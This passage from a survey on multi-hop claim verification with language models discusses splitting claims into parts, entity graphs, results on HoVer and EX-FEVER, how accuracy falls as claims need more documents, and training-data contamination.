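*R*_c rewards a correct verdict, and *R*_l penalizes chains that are too long or too short. *|U|* is the number of facts taken from evidence and *|V|* the number of conclusions, so a chain with six facts and three conclusions gets a higher reward than one with three of each. The other symbols are constants that set the strength and scale of each term.

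The trained model, SCM-GRPO, averaged 71.0%. On HoVer, its accuracy was 73.4% on claims that needed two documents, 63.2% on those that needed three and 60.9% on those that needed four. In a separate test, training on the example chains alone gave 73.3%, and reinforcement learning raised this to 75.4%, so most of the improvement probably came from the examples.

None of this directly tests whether the conclusions follow from the facts. The structure term only counts them, and a model could score higher by listing irrelevant facts. The researchers filtered the example chains mainly by verdict, so chains that reached the right verdict by an invalid step would remain. They discarded only 96 for a wrong verdict, a success rate of 99%. That is surprisingly high, since no system in the paper exceeded 83% on any group of test claims.

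### Graphs of entities instead of sentences

Some systems use a language model to extract a graph from the text, with people, places and things as nodes instead of whole sentences. For the Ford Fusion claim, the chain of reasoning would be the path through the graph from Bayne to the 1997 season.

Kwon and colleagues build graphs like this to check benchmark questions. The method depends on recognising when two names refer to the same thing. One benchmark question confuses the painter Lorenzo Costa the Elder with his grandson of the same name, which creates a false path.

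Lau and colleagues use their network of entities and passages only to find evidence. In *Enhancing Multi-Hop Fact Verification with Structured Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), the extracted knowledge also contributes to the verdict. The system merges its information into a single vector, and a small two-layer network uses that vector to predict the verdict. The extracted relations are readable, but the final prediction is as opaque as in the earlier graph models.

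### How splitting goes wrong

As in retrieval, errors compound when a system checks the parts of a claim separately. Suppose that a claim has *m* parts, that the system judges each part correctly with probability *q*, and that it answers SUPPORTED only if it judges every part true. If errors are independent, its chances of reaching the right verdict are

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{all parts true}) = q^m, \qquad P(\text{correct}\mid\text{one part false}) = 1-(1-q)\,q^{m-1}.$$

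The system wrongly rejects more true claims as claims get longer. With *q* = 0.9, going from two parts to four lowers its accuracy on true claims from 81% to 66%, but raises its accuracy on claims with one false part from 91% to 93%.

The split itself can also be wrong. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out that the verdict may then be wrong even if the system judges every part correctly. Pan and colleagues give the example of a claim that *Bitter Jester* and *The Future of Food* are not both documentaries about food. The program Codex generated checked whether each film was one but joined the results with "and", which tests the opposite of the claim.

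A step that contains a pronoun or a phrase such as "this album" may make no sense on its own. One claim describes the producer of a bluegrass album, then says that "this album" inspired a musical and that "this musical" included a certain character. Codex copied both phrases into separate steps, so the steps FLAN-T5 received did not identify the album or the musical.

Checking a claim without splitting it can also lead to errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a model often accepted a statement with several parts when it had evidence for only some of them. A model could make the same mistake with Hidey and colleagues' example claim that Janet Leigh was from New York and was an author.

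How finely a claim should be split depends partly on the model that checks the parts. According to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), no single splitting policy consistently improves results for both weak and strong verifiers.

### Reading everything at once

The fairest test of splitting compares it with having the same language model read the claim and all the evidence at once. The table shows how much each splitting system gained or lost on HoVer in this comparison. The figures are points of macro-F1 with gold evidence, except in the last row, which gives accuracy.

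| Language model | Splitting system | 2 documents | 3 documents | 4 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | ProgramFC | +2.0 | +2.8 | +8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | HiSS | −1.3 | −8.0 | −2.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Factcheck-GPT | −1.4 | −5.3 | −1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | StepByStepFV | +1.1 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | BiDeV | +3.4 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ReflectFact | +6.6 | +3.8 | +4.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | ProgramFC | +8.5 | +5.3 | +11.2 |

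GPT-4o-mini did worse with HiSS and Factcheck-GPT, which mainly divide the claim and check the pieces, than on its own. It did better with BiDeV, which also clears up vague wording and filters the evidence, and with ReflectFact, which reviews its steps. On EX-FEVER, however, HiSS and Factcheck-GPT both beat the plain model by two to three points.

The large gains for Qwen3-8B may be partly due to a weak baseline. When Qwen3-8B read everything at once, it was right on only 48.3% of four-document claims, no better than guessing. *ReflectFact* reports much higher direct scores for a Qwen3 model, including 76.1 on two-document claims, compared with 56.3% for Qwen3-8B here. Differences in prompts or evidence could explain this gap, and a better prompt might have removed much of ProgramFC's advantage. By contrast, GPT-3.5 scored six to seven points higher on HoVer with direct prediction than with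 ProgramFC, though the settings were less closely matched.

Splitting claims may slow down a strong model without improving its performance. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that dividing claims into single facts left GPT-4's performance almost unchanged, had mixed effects on smaller checkers, and made checking take two to four times as long.

One reason for such mixed results may be that systems split the claim but not the evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested this on 399 rumours from Twitter in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. For each part of a rumour, people marked the passages that confirmed or contradicted it. Splitting significantly improved verdicts when each part came with only its own passages, but didn't help and often did harm when the researchers repeated all the evidence after every part. When a system had to judge the parts itself,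 abstaining on uncertain ones did less damage than giving confident wrong answers.

This may also explain why splitting claims helps some systems that search for evidence. *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of numerical claims, attributes the benefit mainly to better retrieval, especially for claims that are only partly correct. Researchers have to keep retrieval the same to test whether splitting also helps with reasoning.

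Sun, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate*, came close to this by using the same retrieval settings and the same model, DeepSeek-Coder, for five systems. Their system, RRC, searches for up to three entities named in the claim instead of splitting the claim into steps. It then condenses the results into one paragraph and gives a verdict, which it re-evaluates if its confidence is low.

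| Macro-F1 on HoVer, retrieved evidence | 2 documents | 3 documents | 4 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramFC | 69.8 | 60.3 | 56.4 |
| FOLK | 71.8 | 61.3 | 54.9 |
| Bootstrapping | 68.5 | 61.3 | 59.2 |
| BiDeV | 67.9 | 62.0 | 58.9 |
| RRC | 69.3 | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| RRC without reconsidering | 65.2 | 61.7 | 60.5 |

RRC led the next-best system by about two points on three- and four-document claims, where one might expect splitting to help most. That lead is within sampling error if the test used all of HoVer's development claims. When it could not reconsider, RRC fell behind BiDeV on two- and three-document claims. The results suggest that a system can do about as well without splitting, but not that splitting caused the other systems' errors.

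### Accuracy by number of documents

Accuracy still falls as claims need more documents, whether a system receives the gold evidence or has to find it. Guessing gives about 50, so the last column shows how much of a system's margin above 50 disappears between two-document and four-document claims.

| System and model | Evidence | 2 documents | 3 documents | 4 documents | Margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
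| ReflectFact, GPT-4o-mini | Gold | 83.3 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 29% |
| Direct, GPT-4o-mini | Gold | 76.7 | 73.1 | 68.9 | 29% |
| BiDeV, GPT-4o-mini | Gold | 80.1 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 34% |
| BiDeV, DeepSeek-Coder | Retrieved | 67.9 | 62.0 | 58.9 | 50% |
| RRC, DeepSeek-Coder | Retrieved | 69.3 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 43% |
| RRC, Qwen3-32B | Retrieved | 65.8 | 61.2 | 60.5 | 34% |

Longer claims must also be harder to judge, because missing evidence can't explain the fall in the first three rows. Retrieval seems to make the decline steeper, but the rows with retrieved evidence use different language models. In ProgramFC's original results, only the evidence changed, and the system lost 35% of its margin with gold evidence and 62% with retrieved evidence.

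The models in these tests are small or several years old, so the scores probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) compared 12 general language models with a small specialised checker. The best performer was OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, with a few worked examples in its prompt. The specialised checker trailed it notably on HoVer, which suggests that stronger general models help most with claims like those in HoVer. None of the studies here reports accuracy by number of documents for o1 or a later frontier model.

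### Models that have already read Wikipedia

FEVER and HoVer both take their evidence from Wikipedia, which is part of language models' training data. A model may therefore be able to identify Carpentier as the 1997 Rookie of the Year without retrieval. It can then search for his page directly, so a claim designed to need several rounds of retrieval needs fewer.

In 2023, Pan and colleagues tested several language models on HoVer without giving them any evidence. The best scores were 57.2 for claims that need two documents, 54.2 for three and 52.9 for four, barely above guessing. Newer models such as GPT-4.1 store more facts, so these scores are a poor guide to how many claims current models could get right without evidence.

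Scores with gold evidence therefore reflect both reading and memory. ReflectFact tries to separate the two by asking each question again without the evidence. If the answers match, the first may have come from memory, so the model has to answer again and quote the passage that supports it. But the answers also match when the model reads the passage correctly and its memory happens to be right. The model could also answer from memory and then find a quotation to support it. Removing this check lowered macro-F1 by only about one point on HoVer and by two to three on EX-FEVER.

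Written steps also don't show where a system got its answer. If it answers "Patrick Carpentier" in step 3, the name could have come from the page on the 1997 season or from training. Changing the page to name another driver and seeing whether the answer changes would be a better test.

A model's training data can be too recent for a benchmark as well as out of date. HoVer uses Wikipedia from October 2017, and its claims use the present tense for what Trevor Bayne "drives". A model trained on a later version of his page might reject a claim that HoVer's evidence supports.

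Using real claims doesn't remove the problem. Akhter and colleagues limited their evidence to articles published within about two days of each event, so that a system would have to judge the rumours as they spread. But the rumours come from a dataset published in 2016, and the model they used, Qwen3-14B, came out in 2025, so its training data may well include reports of how the events turned out.
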